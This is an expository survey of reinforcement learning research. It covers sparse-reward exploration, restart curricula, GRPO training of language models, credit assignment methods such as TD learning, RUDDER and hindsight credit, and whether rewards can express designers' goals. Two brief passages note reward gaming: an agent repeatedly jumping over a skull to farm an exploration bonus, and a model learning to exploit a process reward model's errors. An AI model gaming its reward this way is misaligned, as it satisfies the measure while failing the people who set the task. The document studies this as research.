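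Exploration bonuses work less well when the agent must follow a long plan. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door, and the agent can finish the level only by saving two keys for the last two doors, but opening the nearer doors gives an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that their agent had too little incentive to save the keys and rarely did so except by accident. While it lasts, a bonus can also change which policy is optimal. Once their agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull.

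### Returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) blame the failures of earlier methods on two other faults, which they call detachment and derailment. Detachment happens when the agent loses track of promising places it has visited. Derailment happens when the agent's exploratory actions stop it from getting back to such a place. For example, suppose an agent knows the first 99 correct actions in a corridor of 100 cells but chooses at random on one step in ten. Half of its random choices are wrong, so it reaches the last cell in about 0.6% of episodes.

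Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places the agent has visited, grouping similar screens together. It then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

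This loop would take eleven attempts on average to find the reward in the ten-cell corridor if it always picked the furthest cell, since each failure uses one attempt and loses no progress.

The loop produces a sequence of actions rather than a policy, and the sequence may fail if anything unexpected happens. A second phase therefore trains a policy on the best sequences, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method for human demonstrations. With sticky actions, the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave the archive the agent's room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A version that played its way back to saved states instead of restoring them averaged 97,728 with the same kind of information, so restoring states accounts for some but not all of the method's success.

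They also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO didn't receive a single reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, even though it grouped states in the same way as Go-Explore. Go-Explore's policies put the object on the right shelf in 99% of trials.

| Paper | Method | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Conditions |
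|---|---|---|---|
| Bellemare and colleagues, 2016 | Pseudo-count bonus | 6,600 | One run |
| Burda and colleagues, 2018 | Prediction-error bonus | 8,152 | Average, sticky actions |
| Salimans and Chen, 2018 | Restarts along a human demonstration | 74,500 | About 10,000 with sticky actions |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Go-Explore | 43,791 | Average, sticky actions |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | Average, sticky actions |

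The scores don't form a fair ranking because the agents had different amounts of training and different kinds of help. An earlier version, *Go-Explore* (2019), had already averaged over 650,000 points when given knowledge of the game.

### Starting closer to the reward

The demonstration method changes D, the distribution of start states, but not the reward. If each corridor episode starts in a uniformly random cell, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 10 episodes instead of once in 1,024. It succeeds half the time from the tenth cell, a quarter of the time from the ninth, and so on, for an average of 0.0999 over the ten cells. With twenty cells, the rate is still about 1 in 20. The agent soon learns the correct action in the tenth cell, and then needs only one lucky choice to succeed from the ninth.

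The easier starts don't change the goal, but they do have to include the cells that matter.

Salimans and Chen take the starting points from a single recorded demonstration. The agent first plays from just before the end. When at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score from that point, the start moves slightly earlier, and this repeats until the agent plays from the beginning. If a reward needs N correct actions, the agent learns them in N stages of up to about N steps each, so the number of steps needed grows as N² instead of 2ᴺ.

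In Montezuma's Revenge, their demonstration scored 71,500 and the trained agent scored 74,500. The agent picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which neither of them had known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The drop to about 10,000 points with sticky actions also suggests that the agent had learned a narrow route through the game rather than how to play it.

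Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) train a robot without a demonstration in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with one state in which the task is already done, such as a ring sitting on its peg. Short bursts of random actions from there produce nearby states, and the robot trains from those. The algorithm keeps the starts from which the robot succeeds sometimes but not always, takes more random actions from them to find slightly harder ones, and repeats. It also reuses some old starts so that the robot doesn't forget them. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces the idea of moving the start gradually away from the goal to earlier work on "learning from easy missions".

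This requires a simulator that can put the robot in any state, a known goal state, and actions that can be at least roughly undone, so that random movement away from the goal finds states from which the robot can get back. The corridor doesn't meet the last condition because no action leads from the tenth cell to the ninth. Random actions from the end would never find the earlier cells, but a demonstration would supply them. Outside a simulator, the first condition is usually the hardest to meet, since a real robot can't be put back into the middle of a fall.

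### When every sampled answer fails

For a language model, restarting in the middle of a task is easy, because the model can continue from any text. The need for such restarts is also plain from the way many reasoning models learn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of G answers to each problem and scores each answer by comparison with the others. If answer i has reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer's advantage is

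Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is here a small number that prevents division by zero. GRPO makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. As *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) shows in a short proof, such a problem adds nothing to the gradient, and neither does a problem that the model always gets right.

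This can happen often even when the model sometimes solves the problem. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no success 85% of the time. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measured the share of problems with no correct answer at different points in training and found a strong negative correlation between that share and performance (r = −0.86). This is weak evidence that the missing gradient causes the worse performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

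*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies. DAPO detects groups whose rewards are all the same and samples again, which avoids wasting an update. But if the model can't solve a problem at all, sampling again produces more failures. RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token. This provides a gradient, but the gradient contains no information about which failed answers came closest.

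*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead starts the model from a partial solution. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. For the rest, the method gives the model the opening of a reference solution to finish. A controller adjusts the length of this prefix until the model succeeds at a chosen rate, so groups of attempts contain both right and wrong answers. The model trains only on the tokens it wrote, and it gets no prefix when tested. The paper reports that this makes a substantial fraction of the previously useless problems learnable.

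This is very close to what Salimans and Chen did, with the reference solution in place of the human demonstration. As the model improves, it needs a shorter prefix to keep the same success rate, so the starting point moves back towards the problem with no prefix. The method also shares the limitation of needing a solution that someone has already written, not just a way of checking the final answer.

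### New solutions or sharper ones

If a model learns only from its own successful answers, it might never learn to solve anything it couldn't already solve with enough tries. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on rewards that a program can check. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models consistently overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

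For example, suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 50%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly finds that the current training recipe mainly preserves the range of problems a model can solve instead of extending it. It also notes the opposing view that this happens only in areas where the original model was already well trained.

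*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure because a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, guessing finds it within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. The paper therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on that measure training helped at every k. This is a serious objection to results at large k, where a model has the most chances to guess correctly, but the stricter measure depends on how well someone can judge the reasoning. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated.

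Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. An agent that acts at random almost always solves the ten-cell corridor within 10,000 attempts, so by pass@10,000 it can already do the task, and training only makes it succeed more reliably. With fifty cells, the same agent would almost certainly fail in any feasible number of attempts, so a trained agent that walked the whole corridor would seem to have learned something new. But trained agents learn the same kind of thing in both corridors, which is the correct action for each cell.

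In practice, the fifty-cell agent couldn't have learned by starting from the first cell every time. It would need easier starts or some other help to get its first reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can likewise take a language model past the limits of ordinary training. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model failed, with the same large sampling budget for both.

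## Tracing a late reward back to the actions that earned it

An agent that receives a reward after many actions has to work out which of them earned it. Marvin Minsky called this the credit assignment problem in 1961. In chess, he wrote, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues), and the player has to divide the credit for a win among those decisions.

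Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth of it. He thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent, and that a machine built this way would be weak at solving problems. His example of a failure was Friedberg's program for writing other programs. It generated lists of 64 instructions at random and, whenever a list worked, made each instruction more likely to appear in the same place again. It solved some very simple problems but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so one success is weak evidence about any single instruction.

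In the ten-cell corridor, every correct action is necessary for the reward, so all ten deserve some credit. Credit for a chess win is harder to divide, because the win may follow thirty good moves, two blunders that the opponent missed and several moves that made no difference.

### Waiting for the final result

The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode ends. The agent then computes the return G that followed each action and moves its estimate towards it:

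Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[G − Q(s, a)]

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first success in the corridor raises the estimate for the correct action from 0 to 0.5 in the tenth cell and to 0.194 in the first. The wrong actions still have estimates of 0, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate will succeed in its next episode.

The corridor is unusually easy because nothing in it is random. In most tasks, G also depends on chance events and mistakes that come after the action. Suppose one of two opening actions is worth 0.1 more than the other on average, while the rest of the episode adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has to try each action about 800 times before the difference between their average returns is twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 10, it needs about 80,000 tries of each.

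### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, updates an estimate after every step instead of waiting for the end. It uses the agent's own estimate for the next action in place of the rest of the return:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The TD error δ is the gap between the old estimate and the one formed from r and Q(s′, a′). The corridor agent's earlier update used the highest estimate in s′ instead of Q(s′, a′), which is a common variant called Q-learning. In both versions, the randomness of only one step affects each update, so it varies much less than an update based on a full return.

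On the first success in the corridor, however, δ is 0 in the first nine cells, because the estimates in the cell after each one are still 0. Only the estimate in the tenth cell changes. The ninth cell's estimate can change the next time the agent moves from there to the tenth, and the eighth cell's can change in a later episode. If the agent updates its estimates in the order it visits the cells, information about the reward moves back at most one cell per episode, so it takes at least nine more episodes to reach the first cell.

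The information usually takes far more than nine episodes to reach the first cell. An agent using Q-learning still chooses at random in every cell that the information hasn't reached, so on average it gets through the ninth cell once in 512 episodes. Updating the eighth cell then takes another 256 episodes on average, the seventh 128, and so on. The total is 1,022 episodes, about as many as it took to find the reward. An agent that stored the successful episode and repeated its updates backwards, from the tenth cell to the first, would need only one pass.

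The other problem is bias, an error that doesn't average out. An update that relies on a wrong estimate passes on the error. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct this bias grows exponentially with the delay of the reward.

If the agent can't see the full state, the bias of one-step TD learning may be permanent. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) describes a task in which the first action decides whether the episode ends with a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same after either action. Suppose the two endings are worth +1 and −1. The agent has only one value estimate for the states in between, which settles at 0 if it takes both first actions equally often. One-step TD learning then gives both first actions a value of 0, however many episodes the agent completes.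 Monte Carlo estimation can give them different values because it uses the actual ending of each episode.

### Credit that fades with time

Eligibility traces let an agent choose a compromise between the two methods. Each state-action pair has a trace e(s, a), which starts at 0. At every step, the agent multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current pair, and then updates every estimate in proportion to its trace:

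Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ·e(s, a)

The number λ, from 0 to 1, controls how quickly the traces fade. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting λ = 1 gives something close to Monte Carlo estimation.

When the agent first succeeds in the corridor with γ = 0.9, the TD error in the tenth cell is 1, and the first cell's trace determines how much of that error reaches it. The trace is 0.387 at λ = 1, 0.150 at λ = 0.9 and 0.00076 at λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, a single success therefore gives all ten cells a substantial update. In a task with random rewards, however, this setting also passes the randomness in every later reward back to every earlier action, which brings back the variance of Monte Carlo estimation.

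All these settings give more credit to more recent actions. Pignatelli and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a task with a key and a door. While exploring, the agent may pick up the key, take hundreds of aimless steps and only then go through the door to the goal. If γλ = 0.99 and there are 300 steps in between, picking up the key has a trace of 0.049, while the last aimless step has a trace of nearly 1. Averaging over enough successes would correct this, because the agent picks up the key in every success but takes different aimless steps each time. But an agent that has only just found the reward has few successes to average. Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that methods relying only on closeness in time usually underperform when effects are delayed.

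When a person watches the agent and reacts within seconds, recency is a much better guide to which actions earned the reward. TAMER, Knox and Stone's method for learning from a human trainer, avoids most of the problem this way.

### Noise in long episodes

For an episode of T steps, a policy-gradient method's basic estimate of how to change the policy is

ĝ = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in the policy's parameters that most increases the log-probability of the action taken at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step on. A high return therefore makes all the actions before it more likely, including those that did not contribute to it.

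This estimate gets noisier as episodes get longer. If every reward has an independent random part with variance 1, the return from the first step has a standard deviation of 10 in an episode of 100 steps and 100 in an episode of 10,000. Every term in the sum contains such noise, so the variance of the sum grows roughly as T². When the only reward comes at the end, that reward doesn't get noisier with episode length, but it still multiplies T terms, so the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to T. Most of those terms may belong to actions that had no effect on the reward.

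Subtracting a baseline helps. The usual baseline is the value of the state, V(s), which leaves an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities must add up to 1. It removes the variation due to being in a good or bad state, but not the variation due to chance events after the action.

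Another remedy is to learn with a lower γ than the task's own. Suppose the task has γ = 1 and the same random rewards with variance 1. Learning with γ = 0.99 keeps the variance of the return below about 50, and its standard deviation below about 7, however long the episode is. But a reward 300 steps away counts for only 0.049 of its value. If an action gives a reward of −0.1 now and 1 after 300 steps, its true value is 0.9, but the agent learns to value it at −0.051 and avoids it.

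More experience doesn't correct this mistake, because the agent is accurately estimating the wrong quantity. Raising γ to 0.999 gives the action a value of 0.641, so the agent takes it, but the limit on the variance rises to about 500. The task's γ defines which behaviour is optimal, so someone who lowers it to reduce noise needs to know roughly how late the important rewards come.

### Moving the reward to an earlier step

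RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, leaves γ at 1 and changes when the agent receives the reward. It trains an LSTM, a type of neural network with an internal memory, to predict the episode's final return after every step. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step:

r̃ₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

Here Ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, and the prediction before the first step counts as 0. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave only the last one. A correction at the end covers any remaining error, so the total is exactly the original return. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the optimal policies stay the same even if the predictor is bad, though a bad predictor can slow learning.

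For an agent that acts at random in the corridor, the ideal prediction is its chance of success. After the correct action in the first cell, that chance is 1/512, so the action earns 1/512. After the correct action in the ninth cell, the chance is 1/2. In the tenth cell, the correct action raises it to 1 and earns 1/2, while the wrong action lowers it to 0 and earns −1/2. An episode that fails in the tenth cell still has a total reward of 0, but the first nine actions now earn positive rewards and the last earns −1/2.

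With an ideal predictor, the expected future reward after any action is 0. An agent in the tenth cell, for example, is equally likely to gain or lose 1/2. Agents can therefore compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards, without estimating future rewards.

The predictor can learn only from episodes whose returns differ. An implementation of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) starts training the LSTM only after the agent has stored more than 256 episodes and seen at least two different returns. If every episode had returned 0, the LSTM would learn to predict 0 everywhere, and all the redistributed rewards would be 0.

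If the network receives ordinary MDP states, the last state can contain everything that determines the final reward. The network could then predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the action that caused the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To avoid it, they give the network the differences between successive states. An important event then appears in the input only when it happens, so the network has to store it to predict the return later.

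They tested the method on a task called The Choice. The first action sends the agent into one of two branches, after which its actions have no effect. It moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, and its reward at the end depends on how often it visited the charged ones, plus a bonus if it chose the right branch. The effect of the visits averages out to 0, so only the bonus makes one branch better. This is the average number of episodes each method needed over 100 trials:

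| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning with traces | 66,141 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay. When the delay became 3.5 times as long, Monte Carlo estimation needed 4.6 times as many episodes and Q-learning needed 5.8 times as many. This growth is only somewhat faster than proportional, so it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that RUDDER's advantage grows exponentially.

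In another task, Trace-Back, the agent must accept a penalty of 50 on its second move to receive 150 at the end, while any other opening earns an immediate 50. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed 1,186 episodes on average and Q-learning with traces needed 44,017. The comparison excludes Monte Carlo estimation, which would solve the task very quickly according to the paper, so Trace-Back tests only methods that pass estimates backwards.

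The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. The policy-gradient learner ended with a higher average score with RUDDER than without it in 29 games, and a lower one in 23. If RUDDER made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports considerable gains on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, four games selected for their delayed rewards. These gains fit the method's purpose, but four games with three training runs each are limited evidence.

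The paper also notes that training the LSTM takes extra time, that the network struggles with very long sequences, and that its errors can create misleading rewards. In the Atari experiments, the LSTM processed sequences in pieces of 500 frames. Pignatelli and colleagues find that redistribution methods in general show consistent benefits in experiments, but find no formal guarantee that these methods assign credit better than TD learning.

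### Judging actions in hindsight

Harutyunyan and colleagues ask how likely it is that the agent took an action, given what happened later, whereas the usual question is what the action will lead to. The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and h(a | s, y) is the probability that the agent took a in s, given that it later reached state y. The ratio h/π measures how relevant the action was to reaching y.

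Suppose an agent starts by going left or right with equal probability, and 90% of the episodes that reach a treasure room began with left. Dividing each action's share of those episodes by its original probability gives 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for right. When an episode reaches the room and earns a reward of 1, the agent credits left with 1.8 and right with 0.2, whichever way it went that time. If one episode in ten reaches the room, the average credits over all episodes are 0.18 for left and 0.02 for right, which equal the chances of reaching the room after each action.

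The general formula is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s)) · rₖ ]

where rₖ is the reward in state sₖ, k steps later, and the average covers episodes that begin with any action the policy might choose. One episode can therefore improve the estimates for actions the agent didn't take. If an action has no effect on reaching a state, the ratio is 1 and the reward there drops out of the action's advantage. This removes noise that ordinary Monte Carlo estimation would include.

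A second version uses the return instead of a later state. If h(a | s, z) is the probability that the agent took action a given a return of z, the action's credit is

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) · z

A corridor episode succeeds only if the agent takes the correct action in every cell, so h = 1. With a random policy, π = 0.5, and each of the ten actions gets a credit of 0.5, no matter how long before the reward the agent took it.

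Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with a standard policy-gradient method on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs for each. The first task was a chain of five states in which every step gave a reward of −1 and a shortcut to the end was always available. Conditioning on later states moved the policy towards the shortcut faster, which helped most when the policy rarely took the shortcut and so had little direct experience of it.

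The second task was the one with identical-looking states, but with random rewards added along the way. When those rewards had a standard deviation of 2, the noise hurt Monte Carlo estimation. The version based on later states was the most robust, while the version based on returns did only about as well as the standard method, because the return contained all the noise. In the third task, two actions usually led to different states, whose rewards averaged 1 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both versions learned faster than the standard method. When the agent couldn't see which state it had reached, only the version based on returns kept its advantage.

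These tasks isolate particular difficulties, and the paper left open whether the method would work with large neural networks. The agent has to learn h from experience, and h changes whenever the policy does. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes the practical challenges of estimating the ratio for policy-gradient methods. Small errors in estimating h can matter a great deal because the return version divides by h. If π = 0.5 and h is really 0.1, the return should be multiplied by −4, but an agent that estimates h as 0.01 will multiply it by −49.

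### What counts as credit

The methods divide credit differently even within a single successful corridor episode. The table shows how much credit each would give to three of the correct actions the first time a random agent succeeds, assuming γ = 1 and, for the last two methods, perfectly accurate predictions.

| Method | First cell | Ninth cell | Tenth cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
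| One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trace with λ = 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.9 | 1 |
| RUDDER | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Hindsight, using returns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers agree informally that credit is an action's influence on an outcome, but measure it in different ways. Many use action values. In one of the survey's examples, the first action alone decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1. The right first action has a value of 1, and so does every action after it. Action values correctly identify all these actions as optimal but don't show that only the first was necessary. The advantage does show this, because it is 0 for every later action.

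The advantage still depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Picking up a key has no value if the agent never opens the door. Some researchers therefore add information about the future to the measure. One version, the counterfactual advantage, uses features of the future that the current action can't affect, such as random events, to separate the action's contribution from luck.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a measure of an action's influence guides the policy and how easily an agent can learn it. A causal measure would remain reliable when the goal changes, but causes are hard to identify from experience alone. Action values are easier to learn but contain little beyond what the current task requires. They don't recommend one measure over the others, so they define credit assignment as approximating whichever one the designer has chosen.

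The disagreement matters less for finding an optimal policy than it appears to in the table. Averaged over enough episodes, and with accurate predictions, Monte Carlo estimation, RUDDER and the hindsight method all rank the correct action above the wrong one in every corridor cell. They differ mainly in how many episodes this takes. A natural test would measure the smallest share of successful episodes from which a method can learn, which the survey lists as an open question. This test would also help show whether an agent failed because it explored too little or because it learned too little from its successes.

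### Credit within a language model's answer

GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same problem, uses one of the simplest credit rules. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This is Monte Carlo estimation with γ = 1 and the group's average reward as the baseline.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct, and its 2,000 tokens include a 300-token detour that the model later abandons. GRPO makes all 2,000 tokens more likely, including the detour. If a wrong answer makes its first mistake at token 900, GRPO also makes the 899 correct tokens before it less likely.

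Comparing answers corrects part of this. If all eight begin with the same sentence and the method doesn't weight answers by length, the correct answer's advantage of about 2.6 cancels the −0.38 from each of the seven wrong ones. The detour appears in only one answer, so nothing cancels its credit. Until the model samples other correct answers without the detour, there is no evidence in training that the detour was unnecessary.

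VinePPO assigns credit more precisely by restarting the model at each step of an answer and sampling several continuations. It uses the share that succeed as the value of the text so far, and the credit for the next step is the change in this value. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 1 of 8 succeeds after it, the step gets a credit of −0.625. As in RUDDER, the credits add up to the difference between the final reward and the value at the start, but VinePPO estimates the values by sampling, without training a network to predict them.

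The extra sampling takes a lot of computation. For an answer with 20 equally long steps, eight continuations from each point add up to the length of about 80 full answers. The estimates are also rough. When the chance of success is one half, the difference between two values, each estimated from eight continuations, has a standard error of 0.25. That is too large to reliably detect a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

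A process reward model replaces the repeated sampling with a network that scores the steps. People can label steps as right or wrong to train it, or a program can restart from each step and record how often the model succeeds. Once trained, the network can score an answer without generating any continuations. But it can misjudge unfinished reasoning, and the model being trained on its scores may learn to exploit those errors.

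Distillation from a stronger model gives a signal for every token. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. In one common form, the signal for a token is

log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the signal is about −3.0. If both give it 0.9, the signal is 0. The student doesn't have to reach a correct answer, so the method works even on problems where every attempt fails and GRPO has no gradient.

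But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, not influence on the result. If the student writes "so", giving it a probability of 0.8 where the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −2.1 even if the choice of word doesn't affect the answer. The teacher also has to be worth copying. A final verdict can reward the student for a solution that the teacher would never have written, while distillation alone would discourage it.

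Credit assignment is harder when a language model works as an agent over many turns, for example by searching websites or editing files. GRPO assigns the same credit to every action in the task. The result may also depend on events outside the model's control, such as a website failing to load, so the credit depends more on luck than it would for a mathematics answer.

Restarts also become computationally demanding. In a 50-turn task, running eight continuations after each turn would take 9,800 extra turns. Each restart must also return the files, web pages and other parts of the environment to their earlier state. That may be possible in a simulated environment, but an agent that has sent an email can't restart from the moment before it did.

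## Does maximising the reward give the right behaviour?

Knox and Stone call MDP reward "flawless by definition" because, along with the transition function, it determines optimal behaviour. Once the discount factor is included, this is true by definition, because a policy is optimal in an MDP if it maximises expected return under R, whatever R is.

The people who set a task usually want a task-optimal policy, meaning one that is best by their own standard. The reward function R is flawless for their purpose only if every MDP-optimal policy is also task-optimal. Suppose a chess player needs a win in the last round of a tournament, so a draw is as bad as a loss. One program wins 40% of its games, draws 25% and loses 35%. Another wins 30% and draws the rest. With the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the second program has the higher expected return (0.30 against 0.05), but the player should use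 the first because it wins more often.

Knox and Stone wrote about tasks with a performance measure that people had agreed on in advance. In Mountain Car, the aim is to reach the hilltop in as few steps as possible, and a reward of −1 per step measures exactly that. "Flawless" is a fair description there. To extend it to MDP reward in general, one has to assume three things:

1. The goal of the task is exactly to maximise expected return under R.
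2. T, γ and D in the MDP match the world in which the agent will act.
3. The agent finds a policy that maximises expected return.

If all three are true, the agent's behaviour is task-optimal.

### Can a reward express every goal?

An easy solution to the tournament player's problem is to give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a suitable reward always exists, because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

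In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined whether Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, can express every task a designer might want. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

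For example, a robot waiter visits two tables every evening and has to offer fish at one and meat at the other, in either order. The state is only the table it is at. If fish-then-meat and meat-then-fish both maximise the return, then fish and meat must be equally good at the first table and equally good at the second. Offering fish at both tables therefore gives the same return, so no reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal. The problem is solved if the state also includes what the robot offered at the first table, as a similar addition did for the coffee robot.

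Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for such a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, which they take as evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. But a random set of policies is an unusual goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about the goals people have.

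Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories when the outcome depends on chance. They prove that a matching Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
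- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when a third lottery replaces the same share of each.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a number from 0 to 1, so it can shrink the difference but not reverse it.

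The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the last is new. The waiter's goal violates the new axiom, because meat at the second table is better than fish if the first table got fish, and worse if the first table got meat.

Goals with a limit can violate independence. Suppose a warehouse robot should make as many deliveries as it can while averaging at most 0.1 collisions a day. Plan A makes 1 delivery a day with no collisions. Plan B makes 10 deliveries a day but averages 0.2 collisions, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays in its dock on heads. Plan A then averages 0.5 deliveries a day with no collisions, and plan B averages 5 deliveries and 0.1 collisions. Plan B is now within the limit, so it is better.

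No reward function can reproduce this reversal, because the coin halves the difference between the plans' expected returns without changing its sign. The designer could instead add a penalty for each collision, but this is a different goal from setting a limit on collisions. A is better with or without the coin if the penalty is larger than the reward for 45 deliveries, and B is better in both cases if it is smaller.

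Risk-averse preferences can violate the new axiom. In an example similar to one from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember its first reward to follow it. As in the waiter example, adding the missing information to the state, here the first reward, solves the problem.

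Completeness may be the hardest axiom to accept. The designer of a self-driving taxi may have no view about how many minutes of delay would justify a small increase in the risk of a crash. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot represent goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Several rewards together can represent more goals, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues accept this but note that goals requiring several rewards violate at least one of the axioms.

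Their theorem also allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, while Knox and Stone define an MDP with a single γ. And proving that a suitable reward exists does little to help a designer write one for a task like driving.

### How people write rewards

Designers often choose rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The eight teams that described how they designed their rewards all started with a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Only one of the ten publications fully specified the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

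A reward designed by trial and error may work only with the agent that the designer tested it on. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that rewards can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings. The experts they observed typically set each reward according to how good they judged an action to be in a given state. This can specify the wrong task, because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, not each one separately.

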